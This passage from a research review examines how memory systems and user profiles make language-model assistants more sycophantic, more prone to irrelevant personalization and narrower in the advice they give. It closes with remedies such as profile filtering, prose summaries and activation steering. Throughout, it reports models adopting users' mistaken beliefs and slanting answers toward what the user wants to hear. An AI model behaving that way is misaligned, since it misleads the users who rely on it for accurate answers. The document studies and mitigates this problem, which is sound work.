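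The way a prompt presents old material matters as well. These are the results for moral questions when the team varied the content and the prompt separately:

| Content | Prompt that presents it as memories | Minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted notes | 31.2% | 27.7% |
| Whole conversation | 21.4% | 12.6% |

Presenting an ordinary conversation as memories raised sycophancy by nearly nine points, even though the wording of the conversation stayed the same. This fits the suspicion that the instruction to personalize contributed to Jain and colleagues' results.

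Memory can also make answers more accurate. When the user's belief was correct, stored notes corrected 38% to 43% of the science answers that the models had initially gotten wrong. The models follow the notes whether the user was right or wrong, and nothing in the notes indicates which.

### Profiles that have no bearing on the question

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 tests to measure over-personalization in the form of irrelevant personal references, repetitive answers and sycophancy. In one test, a keen cook asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two ways of sending web pages, and a reference to kitchens would be irrelevant. Adding a memory system lowered a model's scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. GPT-4o-mini's score for avoiding irrelevant references fell from almost 100 to 48 with Mem0, and its score for resisting false factual claims fell from 81 to 44.

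More than half of the tests concern repetition, so the overall drop does not measure lost accuracy. The retrieval results help explain the errors. The memory systems returned notes even when none were related to the question, and the models gave those notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. The attention scores are consistent with the notes having determined the answer, but they do not prove it.

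Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured accuracy more directly. They added user profiles to questions on arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge whose answers do not depend on the user, and accuracy fell by up to 4.3%. Profiles also narrowed the advice that models gave. GPT-5.4's responses included 87.4% of the options annotated as useful to the person asking when it had no profile, and 34.2% when it had one. A response that omits useful options can mislead the user about what choices exist, even if every statement in it is true.

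*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss in a simulation. Models with 1 and 3 billion weights played students, and models with 7 to 32 billion weights played their teachers. The researchers chose 100 factual questions that a student could not answer alone. The questions resembled subjects in a user's chat history but could not be answered from it. The student could ask follow-up questions until it was ready to give a final answer. Students taught by a personalized model were 10.5% less accurate on average than those taught by an ordinary one.

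The comparison is not a fair test of personalization, because the teachers also received different instructions. The researchers told the ordinary teacher to explain the answer in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, but told the personalized teacher to answer concisely based on the chat history. A short answer may teach less, and telling a teacher to rely on an irrelevant history makes mistakes more likely. Giving both teachers the same instructions would have separated these effects from the effect of the history. No people took part, so the result is also weak evidence of how much a human student would learn.

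### Evidence that factual answers can stay the same

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that personalization had almost no effect on factual sycophancy. They gave nine models about 500 philosophy questions and 500 law questions, each with ten possible answers. Each time, the user claimed to strongly believe a wrong answer. In the personalized condition, the prompt also included an invented persona with randomly chosen traits such as age, education and personality.

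The user's claim reduced average accuracy in philosophy by 14 percentage points without a persona and 15 with one. In law, the reductions were 15 and 16 points. For eight of the nine models in philosophy and seven in law, the persona made no significant difference to how often they adopted the user's wrong answer. In law, Mistral Small adopted it less often with a persona (57.2% of the time) than without one (67.8%).

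The personas changed the tone of the responses. When Kelley and Riedl compared pairs of responses to personal questions, a model judge found the personalized one more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. But the personalized response accepted the user's view of the problem more readily in only 26.8% of pairs. Knowing something about the user apparently helped the models question how that user had framed the problem.

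These findings mostly do not conflict with the others, because the experiments added different information.

| Experiment | Added context | Comparison | Change in sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Profile of the user for whom the message was written | No profile | +7 points |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Profile of a different user | No profile | Little change |
| Bensal and colleagues, GPT-5.2 on science | Notes about the user's mistaken belief | Whole conversation | +2 to +3 points |
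| Kelley and Riedl, philosophy | Random persona | Same wrong claim, no persona | Not significant in 8 of 9 models |

A random persona resembles the profile of a different user, and both had little effect. Kelley and Riedl's questions also already stated what the user believed, whereas in Bensal and colleagues' experiment only the context revealed this. These results suggest that a profile harms factual answers most when it reveals what the user would like to hear.

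The philosophy and law tests could also have missed a modest effect. With about 500 questions in each condition and agreement near 50%, a difference for one model must be about 6 percentage points to be statistically significant. The average effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured is barely larger than that, and many of their models showed a smaller effect.

Kelley and Riedl also used Reddit posts whose authors were at fault, and found that personas did not change how much blame the models assigned. Jain and colleagues found large changes with similar posts, although the posts had nothing to do with the students' own lives. This disagreement is harder to explain, but it may have arisen because Jain and colleagues told the models to personalize, while Kelley and Riedl gave no instruction about how to use the persona. Testing the same profiles with and without that instruction would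 help show whether it caused the difference.

### Withholding the profile

The simplest remedy is to leave the profile out when a question does not need it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend this for factual corrections but did not test it. Wang and colleagues tested a version in which the model first checks whether the question requires the profile and stored notes, then answers. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

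| Model | Avoiding irrelevant references, before | After | Resisting sycophancy, before | After | Resisting sycophancy, no profile or notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.5 | 100.0 | 20.3 | 48.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5 | 81.0 | 0.4 | 21.0 | 55.1 |

The extra step stopped most of the irrelevant references but recovered less than half of the lost resistance to sycophancy, probably because the profile remains in the prompt. A model can avoid mentioning a user's opinion and still slant its answer toward that opinion. Removing the profile before the model sees it would be safer, if another component can reliably decide when to remove it.

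Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing notes after retrieval. The methods that reduced over-personalization most, by up to 20%, often made the model worse at recalling things it should have remembered, by up to 8.5%. The gentler methods kept recall stable but reduced over-personalization by at most 6.7%.

### Changing what memory stores

Bensal and colleagues tested three changes to Mem0. The first adds a warning that notes may contain opinions or misconceptions. The second passes the assistant's replies to the system along with the user's messages. The third replaces the extracted notes with a prose summary that records what each side said. The final column gives accuracy on a separate test of long-term recall.

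| Version | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, moral dilemmas | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mem0 | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's replies included | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summaries | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best and did not reduce recall. They were about as short as ordinary notes, so the improvement did not come from giving the model more text. With summaries, sycophancy on moral questions was 6.1%, still about twice the rate with the whole conversation.

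Neither of the two better versions is ready for a product. To make Mem0 read the assistant's replies, the researchers labelled them as the user's, so the notes sometimes recorded both the mistake and its correction as coming from the same person. The summaries have no way to replace outdated information, so contradictions would build up over months of use. A memory system that stored the belief, the correction and who expressed each would avoid the misattribution.

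### Correcting the activations

Sun and colleagues correct the model while it runs, with a method called FPPS. It resembles the gated steering used against toxicity:

1. Find the layer at which the user's history most changes how well the model predicts correct answers.
2. Train a classifier on that layer's activations to tell factual questions that the history spoiled from personal questions that need it.
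3. For each new question, use the classifier's probability p that the history is harmful to decide how to edit the activation.

If h is the activation without the history and h′ the activation with it, the history has added v = h′ − h. The "hard" version subtracts v whenever p reaches a threshold, which restores h. The "soft" version instead adds

γ(p − 0.5) × s,

where γ is the steering strength and s points from the average activation for personal questions to the average for factual ones. A p above 0.5 pushes the model toward factual answering, and a p below 0.5 pushes it toward using the history. The mixed version makes the soft edit below the threshold and the hard edit above it.

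The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B when its prompt contained retrieved chat history.

| Version | Personal questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35.6 | 8.8 |
| Soft | 36.0 | 31.2 |
| Hard | 25.6 | 80.8 |
| Mixed | 34.8 | 80.4 |

The mixed version recovered factual accuracy with almost no loss in performance on personal questions. In the teaching simulation, it raised the students' accuracy by 7.0% on average, making up part of the 10.5% loss.

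However, the uncorrected score of 8.8% is partly due to a bad prompt, under which the model had to answer from the chat history even when the history was irrelevant. Most of the gain comes from the hard edit, which cancels the history's effect at the chosen layer. A developer might get a similar result by sorting the questions first and sending the factual ones without any history, which would also work on models whose activations the developer can't access. The main results do not include that comparison. The two kinds of question were also easy to tell apart, since one was about the user's past and the other about facts from Wikipedia. Many real questions mix the two, such as whether a medicine is safe for someone with the user's allergies.

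### An example: the steak and the web page

Suppose a profile records that a user likes short, friendly replies, owns a cast-iron pan and believes that searing a steak seals in its juices. The belief is false. Searing browns the surface and adds flavor, but the crust does not hold moisture in. The user asks one question about steak and another about the web.

| Item in the profile | "Does searing keep a steak juicy?" | "How does HTTPS differ from HTTP?" |
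|---|---|---|
| Likes short, friendly replies | Use for tone | Use for tone |
| Owns a cast-iron pan | Use for practical advice | Leave out |
| Believes searing seals in juices | Use only to decide what to explain | Leave out |

A good answer to the first question might be "Sadly not, but it's still worth doing! Searing adds flavor, and your cast-iron pan is perfect for it. To keep the steak juicy, take care not to overcook it." A sycophantic answer would have the same length and warmth but begin with "Yes". The answer about HTTPS should be just as short and friendly, explain that HTTPS encrypts the connection, and not mention cooking.

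A developer can test for this by reversing the belief in the profile and asking again. The wording may change, but the answer about searing should still be no. When Wang and colleagues reversed users' preferences in a test of slanted answers, 94.8% of the responses switched sides.

The developer should also test whether the tone setting changes the facts in an answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. If the friendly answer contradicts the neutral one, the system could write the neutral answer first, then adjust only its style and check that the facts haven't changed.
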